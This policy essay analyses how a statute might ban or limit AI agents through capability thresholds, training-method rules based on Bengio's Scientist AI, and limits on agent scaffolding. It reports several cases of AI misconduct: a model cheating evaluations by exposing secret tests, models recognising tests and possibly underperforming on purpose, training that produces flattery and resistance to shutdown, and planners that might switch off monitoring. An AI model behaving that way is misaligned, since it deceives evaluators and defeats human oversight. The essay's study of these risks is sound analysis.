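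US federal judges who assess scientific evidence under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) consider, among other things, whether a method has a known error rate, whether standards control its use and whether specialists accept it. Neither method has a known error rate for commercial language models or an agreed threshold. MacDermott and colleagues demonstrated theirs on small simulated worlds. A legislature could fund work to change this, but it couldn't sensibly base a penalty on either method today.

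### Effort, cheating and models that recognise tests

Unlike most measurements, tests of skill give lower results when the tester makes less effort. Better scaffolding, more attempts or a larger budget can all raise a model's score. When METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it had access for ten business days and used five tasks. This was enough for a preliminary view of whether the model speeds up AI research, but METR did not set out to check compliance with any threshold. A developer facing a ban would benefit from a test that short, because it could understate what the model can do.

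A statute could define the score as the best result anyone obtains, but then a model that was lawful in January would become illegal in June if someone else published better scaffolding. Fixing the scaffolding, budget and number of attempts in advance makes the result predictable, which matters more if the penalty is criminal, but it misses what a more determined user could get out of the model.

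Cheating makes the score harder to interpret. In a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffolding. In one task the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs.

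If a tester counts runs in which a model cheated as failures, the model looks less capable and may escape the ban. If the tester counts them as successes, the score credits the model with an eight-hour job it didn't do. It would be better to fix the flaw in the task, run it again, and report the cheating separately, because going outside an assigned task is close to what supporters of a mandate fear.

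A model may also work out that it is being tested. Osogami points out that an agent could behave harmlessly whenever it recognises a test environment, or until a date by which it will be in use, and compares this to how people act in job interviews. Under a capability limit, the equivalent would be a model that deliberately scores low on capability tests.

Models have some of the ability this requires. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test transcripts and records of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Newer models are probably better at this. The study doesn't show that a model would fail a test on purpose.

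A legal test needs defences against this anyway. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it produces before an answer. An examiner who reads that text can catch a model that writes about being tested, though not one that leaves it unwritten. A statute should therefore give official testers access at least as deep as this. (Some researchers go further and argue that nobody can safely test a sufficiently capable planner at all.)

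### Whether answering and planning can be separated

A limit on planning skill would be easier to accept if it spared the best question-answering systems, but the evidence, though thin, suggests it wouldn't. On the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with 170 and scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.1, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A few leading models can't establish a general correlation between the two skills, but reinforcement learning is a likely reason for one. It has driven the gains in both fields because a computer can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An eight-hour limit would probably remove the best mathematical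 adviser along with the best programming agent.

Models can be good at mathematics and still do poorly on work that nobody can check automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A drafter could base the limit on open-ended work without restricting mathematical advisers. Such a limit would forbid almost nothing today. It would also be harder to apply, since METR's Matt Putz, whom Faisal quotes, calls these tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

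The choice of tasks can change a score more than any statistical correction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that companies published about their own work. He found that at 80% success the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure, which Faisal gives as about 16 minutes. The benchmark estimate would therefore be nearly nine hours. Some of a company's internal tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would exaggerate the gap. Even so, a model could exceed an eight-hour limit on one set of tasks and fall far short of it on the other.

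### Imperfect tests in other fields

Defenders of a capability test can answer that the law often uses crude measurements. Most US states make it an offence in itself to drive with a blood-alcohol level of 0.08% or more, although some people drive badly below that level and others drive tolerably above it. The limit works because people know it in advance and competent testers get nearly the same reading.

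The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the provider may contest this. Osogami calls such thresholds arbitrary. They also miss ability that comes from computation at the time of use, which a performance test would detect. A time horizon may therefore be a better trigger than training compute, despite its faults.

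A regulator could also allow for measurement error, as police often do with speeding, and act only when the whole confidence interval lies above the limit. Under an eight-hour limit at 50% success, Opus 4.6 would be lawful because its interval starts at 5.3 hours, while the early Mythos Preview would be illegal because its interval starts at 8.5. This rule protects developers from bad luck, but it also gives them a reason to measure poorly, since a test suite with fewer long tasks produces wider intervals. The regulator would therefore have to build the suite itself.

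A driver's blood can't react to an alcohol test, but an AI model might recognise a capability test and hold back. Car emissions tests are a closer comparison. In 2015 US regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only then. US law already banned such "defeat devices", and a capability statute could likewise ban training a model to score low. But Volkswagen's engineers had written that software, whereas a model might learn to hold back without anybody intending it, in which case there would be no guilty engineer to prosecute. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the Volkswagen problem by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to compare a model's test score with logs of the work it completes for customers.

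## Defining an agent by how it was trained

A training-method test defines an agent by what its developer rewarded. A judge would ask whether the developer ever adjusted the model to make some result more likely, such as a finished task or a pleased customer. If so, the model would count as an agent even if it is now only a chatbot with no tools.

LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025, describes agency as a combination of affordances (what a system can reach and do), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. An interface test measures affordances, and a capability test roughly measures intelligence. The training-method test doesn't measure goal-directedness, but it forbids the kind of training that is supposed to produce it. This approach suits LawZero, which wants to limit affordances and goal-directedness while intelligence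 grows.

The test handles some hard cases well. The boiler controller passes because nobody trained it. The chatbot whose commands a clerk pastes in unread fails if its developer trained it on rewards, as almost all developers now do. But the test still classifies the invoice adviser and the invoice payer the same way if they share a network.

### Implicit agency

The case for regulating rewards rests on a theory of how models come to misbehave. Bengio's September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* distinguishes three uses of reinforcement learning. Developers reward models for correct answers to problems that a computer can check, for completing tasks with software tools, and for answers that human raters approve of. After training, the system keeps behaving in ways that earned rewards. Raters often prefer text that agrees with them, so models learn to flatter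 them without anyone asking for it. Staying in operation helps with almost any task, so training on tasks may also lead models to resist being shut down.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call this "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may be unable to detect in a system's stated answers. Bengio presents his account as a set of hypotheses, and a legislature that adopted the test would be relying on them. He also attributes implicit agency to imitation, because the people who wrote the training text had goals, and a model that reproduces their patterns reproduces some of those goals too. A rule about rewards alone would not address goals acquired this way.

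### How Scientist AI would work

Scientist AI is the most complete published design that would pass the test. Bengio and colleagues set out its requirements but don't give a finished algorithm for some parts, including the software that prepares the data.

Suppose an email says that a supplier's bank details have changed. An ordinary language model learns to continue text like this. LawZero would first rewrite the email as a record that, on a given date, someone using the supplier's address claimed the details had changed. That record is true even if the claim is false. The system would treat the claim itself as a separate hypothesis and estimate how likely it is to be true. Bengio and colleagues call this rewriting contextualisation. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements enter the data as facts.

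They then train a neural network, the Predictor, to take a question and some context and return a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability a reasoner would reach by giving every possible explanation a starting weight and then adjusting the weights by how well each explanation accounts for the evidence. Suppose that each month one supplier in 100 really changes its bank and sends such an email, while fraudsters send one in the name of one supplier in 200. Genuine emails then outnumber fraudulent ones two to one, so the posterior probability that the details have changed is two thirds. In symbols, the target is

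P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

y is the statement in question, x is the context, D_n is the dataset of n records, and P_0 contains the starting weights, which might favour simpler explanations.

Nobody can compute this exactly for every statement in a human language, so the Predictor approximates it. A component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as "the email came from a lookalike address". The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages over them. Whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer must also propose that the claim is true. Otherwise the system might learn only what people tend to say.

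The central rule is that developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of people using its answers. This property is called consequence invariance. The Predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If it gives a poor forecast of a supplier's bankruptcy, training corrects it for departing from what the data support, but never for helping to cause the bankruptcy. The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run, though engineers may record the effects of earlier answers in a larger dataset for a later run.

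Formally, the rule requires training to be symmetric, meaning that it must proceed in the same way if someone swaps the labels on future events that are equally likely under the starting weights. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down one step at a time, where forecasting "up" makes an upward step more likely. A system steering the number to +10 would forecast "up" below 10 and "down" above it. Swapping "up" and "down" turns this into steering to −10, so a Predictor with the required symmetry cannot favour one target over the other. It could still steer towards zero, which the swap leaves unchanged, so the protection depends on which symmetries are available.

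The system explicitly takes consequences into account at the last stage, in the scaffolding. Designers describe a harmful event in words, and a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the event is if the system releases an answer and if it stays silent. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds of the event by more than a set factor. For example, if the probability of a harm is 1% with silence and 3% with the answer, the odds roughly triple, so a guardrail that allows no more than a doubling would block the answer.

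### The safety bound

Because the guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, a Predictor that consistently underestimated harm would defeat it. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to show that training is very unlikely to produce one. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail, over a whole period of use, would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a limit the designers choose, compared with giving no answers at all. Their theorem is

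probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A vast number of untrained, randomly initialised networks can be sorted into bands by how far their answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the highest share of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous networks within a band. With invented numbers, if R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network is at most one in a million.

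They expect R_shell to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only by misjudging 100 critical moments for each of them. If each misjudgement had an independent 1% chance of happening, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^-20000. They say that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. That caveat matters because errors in neural networks are often related. A single flaw, such as a tendency to read despair as sarcasm, could produce thousands of the required misjudgements at once. They accept in the appendix that the argument weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that are common among networks with similar overall error.

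The proof takes only a few lines, but it depends on the assumption that C_bad is small. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors. Neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute the assumption, but finding none would not establish it, which is a problem for a regulator who has to certify a system.

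The safety result also depends on several other assumptions. The guarded system must be safe when it uses the exact posterior. Checking each answer does not guarantee this, because many individually acceptable answers can together cause harm. The Predictor must interpret the words in a question as the person asking does, and the data and starting weights must not have been rigged. Readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad can rely instead on a weaker result, that with unlimited computing power the Predictor approaches the posterior and inherits its safety.

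Bengio and colleagues exclude several risks from their safety argument: honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, adversarial questions, groups of interacting Predictors, and agents built on top of a Predictor. They also concede that a network might hold internal representations that never appear in the Explainer's statements. They measure safety against what the data support, so a Predictor that matches the data perfectly can still miss a hazard if the data contain too little information about it.

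### The 2025 proposal and the missing experiments

Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). That version had a world model, which formed theories to explain the evidence, and an inference machine, which used those theories to give several possible answers to a question, with their probabilities. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that the 2025 paper did not say exactly what the world model covered, or whether it included people's minds. The 2026 design does include them, since its Predictor also estimates the probabilities of intentions and beliefs. The 2026 paper also adds the formal definition of consequence invariance and the bound.

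No published experiment tests the central claim at scale. The one experimental paper on LawZero's research page studies existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, by blanking out part of the activity or adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered perfectly. This matters for safety because similar disturbances occur in training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. But the paper does not test whether a Predictor trained as LawZero proposes would be free of goals.

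LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the July announcement of the safety paper, describes experiments the team has proposed. Researchers could train many Predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar error. They could also retrain an existing language model on contextualised data and check whether it became safer, although the full design starts from an untrained network.

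LawZero now has the means to attempt this. In July 2026 NVIDIA donated computing resources for it to train and evaluate core components at scale (LawZero, 2026), and in September Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million in funding. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Patriquin (2026) also reports, in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, that LawZero's immediate aim is a tool attached to other companies' models.

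The first customers would therefore mostly be firms that run agents, and a tool-only mandate might forbid those agents. The guardrail would also violate a requirement to build only question-answering systems, as would a bank's fraud filter.

### Three training recipes under one statute

A legislature could copy the paper's rule and make it an offence to train an advanced model with any signal that rewards, ranks or selects it because of the consequences of using its answers. Prosecutors might then bring cases over three common training methods.

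To train a model on human feedback, a developer shows raters pairs of answers and adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Bengio and colleagues object to this because it rewards answers for their effect on the rater. The developer's lawyer would reply that the rater marked a piece of text, as an examiner marks an essay, and that nobody had yet used the answer for anything. The statute's wording doesn't settle the argument, so a drafter would have to state that a rater's approval counts as a consequence.

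With that addition, the ban would cover almost every chatbot on the market, including those with no tools. Developers would also lose one of their main ways to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. Scientist AI would use the guardrail for refusals instead, but no one has yet shown that this works as well in a commercial product.

Suppose a developer rewards a reasoning model whenever a computer accepts its mathematical proof. A proof's validity does not depend on what happens after anyone reads it, so this training would probably comply with a ban on rewarding such later effects. A ban on rewarding outcomes of any kind would forbid it, along with the method behind much of AI's recent progress in mathematics. Bengio's essay lists this kind of training as one that produces goal-seeking systems. His design excludes it on other grounds, because the training objective must have the Bayesian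 posterior as its only optimum.

The exemption is hard to limit to proofs. A developer can train an invoice agent entirely in a simulated bank, where no payment has real consequences, and claim the same treatment. One solution would be to test whether the reward depends on the state of something, real or simulated, that the model's output changed. A simulated account balance or a rater's opinion would count, but a proof checked against fixed rules would not. Code is harder to classify, because testing a program means running it, which changes files on the test machine. A proof model could also find a bug that makes the checker accept invalid proofs. The developer would then be rewarding an effect on the checker without having changed the training code.

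**Imitating agents.** A third developer collects a million transcripts of AI agents at work. Each contains a goal, the state of a ledger, a command, the result and the next command. The developer trains a model to predict the next word of these transcripts and never rewards it. This training complies with the letter of the statute. But when someone gives the model a goal and a ledger, it outputs the command an agent would have issued. If it is run in a loop with a connection to a bank, it pays invoices much as the original agents did.

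Imitation can transfer skills that another model acquired through rewards. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller models trained on the written reasoning of its larger R1 model. They reasoned far better than the models they were built from, without further reinforcement learning. If a developer trains only on transcripts in which the agent succeeded, selecting the data partly serves the purpose of a reward. The statute's wording covers signals used to select a model but would miss signals used to select its training data.

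The full Scientist AI design deals with this through contextualisation. The system would learn that a particular agent issued a command, as a fact about that agent, and would not learn to issue the command itself. A legislature that copied only the rule about rewards would lose this protection. It could also forbid training on the output of reward-trained models, but so much text on the web now comes from such models that few developers could prove their data contained none. A workable ban would probably have to cover only deliberate collection of that output, so enforcing it would require proving intent.

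### What an inspector would need to see

An inspector cannot tell from the finished model how its developer trained it, so enforcement would depend on records. US organic farming rules have the same problem. An inspector cannot tell from a tomato how the farmer grew it, so certified farms keep records for five years and accept a yearly inspection. Laboratories can test the tomato for pesticide residue, but no comparable test exists for the rewards a developer used in training.

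Inspectors would need the training code to find out what the objective measured and how the software adjusted the model. They would also need the training data, with enough history to show where transcripts came from and which ones the developer discarded. They would need the reward records too, including the instructions to raters and the programs that scored answers automatically. The developer might still hand over code that did not produce the model. If the law gave inspectors enough access, they could check by rerunning some training steps from a saved intermediate copy of the model and comparing the results.

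The choice between versions is easy to overlook. A developer could train ten versions by pure prediction, try each on a tenth of its customers and keep the one with the most renewals. The training code would contain no reward, yet the developer would have selected a model for its consequences, which the paper's rule expressly forbids. Companies often choose between product versions this way. Picking one of ten versions conveys at most about 3.3 bits about what customers like, far less than millions of rewards would, so a statute could reasonably allow a few such comparisons. A developer that tested thousands of versions in succession would be much closer to reinforcement learning.

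Bengio and colleagues describe the formal version of consequence invariance as difficult to test or certify from a model's outward behaviour, so it would help an inspector less than its precision suggests. They also leave its exact relationship to the plain-language rule for future work. However, they offer a construction that an inspector could look for, which trains beliefs about the past and forecasts of the future with separate objectives and uses a command in the code to prevent errors in the forecasts from changing the beliefs. They think this is enough to satisfy the plain-language rule, but have not analysed whether it satisfies the formal version. A regulator could approve the construction as a safe harbour, much as building codes list approved wall designs so that builders don't have to prove each wall sound.

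### Asking a predictor for a plan

Bengio and colleagues address Yudkowsky's worry about forecasts that come true only because people act on them. Suppose that publishing a 5% risk of a supplier's bankruptcy would reassure its customers and keep the risk at 5%, while publishing a 90% risk would drive them away and raise the risk to 90%. Either forecast would be accurate once published. The scaffolding, rather than the Predictor, is supposed to choose between them, using a written rule that may prefer the forecast with the lower chance of harm. A written rule makes the choice more open than leaving it to a trained network would, but software presented as only answering questions is still choosing between two futures.

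A broader objection is that anyone can use a good enough predictor to find which action would achieve a goal. A program could list fifty payment plans, use the Predictor to estimate how likely the firm is to get through the month without a late fee under each, and carry out the best. Such a program needs only a few lines of code, and it turns a tool into an agent as Karnofsky describes one, even though the Predictor's training complied with the statute.

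Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees do not prevent people from using the Predictor as part of an agent, and LawZero is itself researching agentic extensions. (Bengio also co-authored a 2024 proposal to ban long-term planning agents.) They argue that such an agent's goal would be explicit, in code that an auditor can read, instead of hidden in a network's weights.

This is an advantage if the worry is about goals that nobody chose, but the search for plans can bring the danger back. If switching off a monitoring system would make a goal easier to reach, an accurate Predictor will predict that, and a program that picks the highest-scoring plan may switch it off even without a hidden goal. To prevent this, the designers would have to have included that harm in their description, and the guardrail would have to recognise it and block the plan.

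## Turning a question-answering model into an agent

The program that turns an ordinary chatbot into an agent is even simpler than one that picks payment plans with a Predictor, and most agents on sale in 2026 are more elaborate versions of it.

### The agent loop

In plain pseudocode, the program looks like this:

```
history = the goal + a list of permitted commands
repeat at most 50 times:
    reply = ask the model for the next step, given the history
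    if reply is "finished":
        stop
    if the command in reply is on the permitted list:
        result = run the command
    else:
        result = "that command is not permitted"
    history = history + reply + result
```

Suppose someone wants to rename three holiday photos by date. The model is permitted to use commands that list a folder, read a photo's details and rename a file. On the first pass, the model outputs a command to list the folder, and the program runs it and adds the three file names to the history. The next three passes fetch the dates, which are 14 June for two photos and 15 June for the third. On the fifth pass, the program renames the first photo "14 June". On the sixth, it tries to give the second photo the same name, fails, and adds the error message to the history. On the seventh, the model proposes "14 June (2)", which works. The eighth pass renames the last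 photo, and on the ninth the model replies "finished".

All the model did was answer the same question nine times. Because each result went back into the history, it could correct the name clash, which a list of steps written in advance would probably have missed.

An autonomy cap would also be part of this code. The second line limits the number of unsupervised steps, and a rule requiring human approval before the program runs a command would add one more line. Whoever runs the program can delete either line in seconds.

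### From ReAct to Claude Code

Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google published the ReAct method in October 2022. They prompted a language model to alternate written reasoning with actions, such as a Wikipedia search, and to read each result before the next step. In a simulated household and a simulated online shop, the model beat systems trained specifically for those environments, with only one or two worked examples in its prompt.

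Auto-GPT brought the idea to the public in March 2023. It prompted GPT-4 to break a goal into sub-tasks, rank them, store them and carry them out, with access to the internet. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reports that Auto-GPT was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub that April. But users often found that it repeated itself or lost track of the goal. The paper also describes tests of four other agents from that year, which could generally find a password in a file system but could not create a Bitcoin wallet.

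Much of the failure comes from errors compounding over many steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it completes a fifty-step task about 8% of the time. At 99%, it completes the task about 60% of the time. A slightly better model can therefore make a useless loop useful.

Commercial products followed as models improved. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI released its Codex agent in May, while open-source programmers built alternatives such as OpenHands and OpenCode. These products add file editors, long instructions and ways of shortening the history when it grows too long. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens (short pieces of text) of instructions and tool descriptions at every step. The open-source mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 and gives the model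 a single tool, the command line.

The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent is roughly 100 lines of Python. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to fix, mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with the later Claude Opus 4.5.

### How much the scaffolding adds

Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a finished model, including tools, better prompts and scaffolding. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing power the original training would have needed to achieve the same result. Most had a gain above 5, and the extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

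One agent program, for instance, let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a programming test. Training GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much computing power, so the gain was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computing power. The agent needed no extra training but used about 80 times as much computing power per problem. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also could not calculate a gain for tasks the bare model cannot do at all, such as operating laboratory equipment, and a tool-only mandate mostly concerns such tasks.

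One proposal is a safety buffer, in which protective measures begin before a model reaches the level of ability that regulators consider dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise concluded that policy may need to anticipate what people will add to a model after its release. Both ideas fit a limit on capabilities better than a ban on agents.

Later researchers tested the same model under different scaffolding. The rows below come from the survey, Liu and Han, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which reports results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). The rows do not all use the same tasks.

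| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.6 | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% (HAL Generalist) | 68% (SWE-agent) | 34 | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| GPT-5 Medium | 12% (HAL Generalist) | 46% (SWE-agent) | 34 | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
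| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 77.6% (OpenHands) | 0.8 | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% (mini-SWE-agent) | 95.1% (Claude Code) | 2.0 | Liu and Han |

Poor connections between the agent and the test may explain part of the large gaps. Liu and Han cite a program that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to its benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. They also point out that most comparisons use a single run, even though an agent's score varies between identical runs.

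They therefore compared the effect of each switch with the variation between repeat runs. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, without internet access because most DeepSeek and Qwen attempts in early runs had fetched the published fix. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the scaffolding changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning an identical set-up, while switching the model changed 26%. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models. The scaffolding did matter for some models. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue replies that had hit a length limit, and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks.

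A second large experiment had a similar result. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) covers three open-weight models, each in three kinds of scaffolding, on 642 programming tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in success, and the choice of scaffolding explained 0.3%. Most of the rest came from differences between tasks or was unexplained.

Scaffolding matters more in some other kinds of work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently the same models rank when the scaffolding changes, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on a benchmark about reproducing research results but 0.15 on one about using websites, with wide error ranges. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares 66 combinations of model and scaffolding. On command-line tasks, Claude beats GPT in OpenHands but loses to it in three other programs, in one by 30 points. *The Double Measurement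 Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a much smaller test, in which three models each attempted 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffolding altered one model's score by four tasks, and all three models did worst with ReAct.

A law that covered only polished agent products would miss most of what makes programming agents capable, because a strong model does nearly as well when run by a hundred-line script as in such a product.

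A law against the loop itself could also miss systems such as Agentless, which has no open-ended loop but did better than SWE-agent with GPT-4o. Agentless prompts the model with a fixed series of questions about where the fault is, what the repair should be and how to test it. Like the invoice program that makes a single call to a model, it falls outside Anthropic's definition of an agent, although it does much of the same job as SWE-agent.

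### The argument for reaching question-answering models too

Critics of a ban on agents can put their case in three premises:

1. A capable question-answering model can name the next step towards a goal, well enough and often enough to reach the goal.
2. Ordinary code can carry out that step and report the result.
3. A law cannot effectively stop people from combining the two.

If all three hold, a ban on agents fails unless it also restricts question-answering models.

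The weak form of the first premise is hard to deny. "What should I do next?" is a question, and an adviser that could not answer it would be of little use to a clerk. A developer could train a model to refuse to write commands, but that would make it less useful to programmers, who often ask chatbots for them. Bengio and colleagues accept that even Scientist AI could serve as part of an agent. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a system asked for the best plan might well propose using itself, since it may be the most capable resource its owner has.

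The second premise is nearly always true of work done on a computer. Osmond and Jego describe a business that takes an open-weight model, uses the free software library LangChain to run it in a loop, and connects it to a live database. The premise is weaker where an institution controls access. A ten-line program can produce a payment request, for example, but a bank decides whether to accept it. The premise is also weaker for physical work, which needs machines, although Davidson and colleagues describe a system that produced several chemicals using instructions GPT-4 wrote for a liquid-handling robot.

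### Can models never trained to act do well in the loop?

The strong form of the first premise is about performance over many steps. Success with Claude or GPT is weak evidence for it, because their developers train them on agent tasks. If a tool-only mandate also covered training, future models would not be trained on such tasks.

Weak models do badly with tools they haven't been trained to use. *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (2025) reports that when Llama 3 models were told to use such tools, they called them, often correctly, but their overall scores fell.

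Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, come closer to testing a strong answerer. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model mainly on single questions from an Agentless-style pipeline, then on 5,016 transcripts of an agent fixing software. Run in a loop, it solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model they had started from needed about 400 million tokens of transcripts to reach its best result. The model already trained to answer questions matched that result with about 8 million, so skill at answering greatly reduced the data needed to teach it to act.

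The experiment was not completely clean, because the early training also included synthetic examples of agents at work. The same caution applies to Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). Yandex gave two versions of the model the same short course of agent training. The version that also had an extra stage of training on difficult reasoning and agent tasks scored 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 31.0% for the other. Yandex found that examples of reasoning alone did not produce strong results, and that adding records of tool use helped.

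Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) show in *SERA* that the extra training costs little. They took Qwen 3-32B, an open-weight model that solved 24.4% of the tasks when run in a loop, and trained it to imitate transcripts from a stronger agent. The trained model solved 49.5%. About $2,000 was enough to beat earlier fully open-source agents, and about $9,000 to match a strong open-weight one. The model learned just as well from transcripts that had not been checked for correct repairs.

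A worldwide ban would cut off the supply of new agents to imitate, but Shen and colleagues have already published more than 200,000 transcripts. Their method, like other imitation methods, would also fall outside a ban on training with rewards.

None of these experiments used a leading model that had seen no agent data, but they suggest that such a model would start badly and improve quickly with cheap training. That matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. Customers who use a model through its developer's website can retrain it only if the developer lets them, and must otherwise rely on instructions and examples in the prompt. The first premise is therefore much stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

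### Gwern Branwen's argument from competition

Even if conversion is easy, people need a reason to do it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, gives two reasons.

The first is economic. The slowest part of a process limits its speed. If a clerk's approval takes half the time needed to pay an invoice, automating everything else can at most double the speed. Branwen also argued that people add less as machines improve. In chess matches between teams of people and computers, the people at first chose most of the moves, but from around 2007 human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games. If approving payments works the same way, an autonomy cap might eventually make the results worse as well as slower.

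The second reason is that acting can make a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, try things out and see what happens, while a tool can only make its best guess from the data it has. Branwen offered a short proof that agents are never worse than tools, since an agent can always decline to act and simply answer. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, which the Llama 3 models had not.

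The economic argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It*, says AI companies are making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. The evidence for the argument about intelligence is more mixed. Language models gained most of their general knowledge by predicting fixed collections of text, which is how Branwen expected the inferior tools to learn. Reinforcement learning then produced large gains in mathematics and programming, much as Branwen predicted. Branwen later added that the danger of planning inside tools had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, trained only on prediction, turned out to imitate agents.

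For a legislator, this is mainly an argument against relying on companies to refrain voluntarily from selling agents. If each firm loses business by selling only tools, a rule that binds all of them removes the disadvantage, at least within one country. Branwen conceded that legal regulation "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but insisted that the pressure to adopt them would remain.

### Raising the cost of conversion

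Defenders of a mandate can accept the first two premises and dispute the third, because laws often work without making an offence impossible. A skilled machinist can convert some semi-automatic rifles to fire automatically, and US federal law treats the conversion part itself as a machine gun. The law worked best while conversion took skill, and for decades few criminals used such weapons. In recent years cheap conversion devices for pistols have spread, and police have recovered them in growing numbers.

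Turning a question-answering model into an agent takes little skill or money. Liu and Han paid about 40 cents for each attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 at a hard programming task, in any of the three programs. Only the law could make it expensive, through fines, lost customers or a bank's refusal to connect the software. A payments company could hardly sell an illegal agent in secret, so a ban would probably end most commercial use.

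A ban could also limit the scale of private conversions. An agent built on a hosted model may call it more than a hundred times for one task, repeating most of the previous history each time, so the model's developer could look for that pattern or limit the number of calls. Neither measure would stop someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers.

Whether the remaining conversions matter depends on what the law is for. Mistaken payments and automated fraud grow roughly with the number of agents in use, so a law that removed nine in ten agents would prevent much of the harm. If the law is meant to stop one very capable system from escaping human control, a single conversion could defeat that purpose, and such a conversion would become more dangerous as the lawful question-answering models improved.

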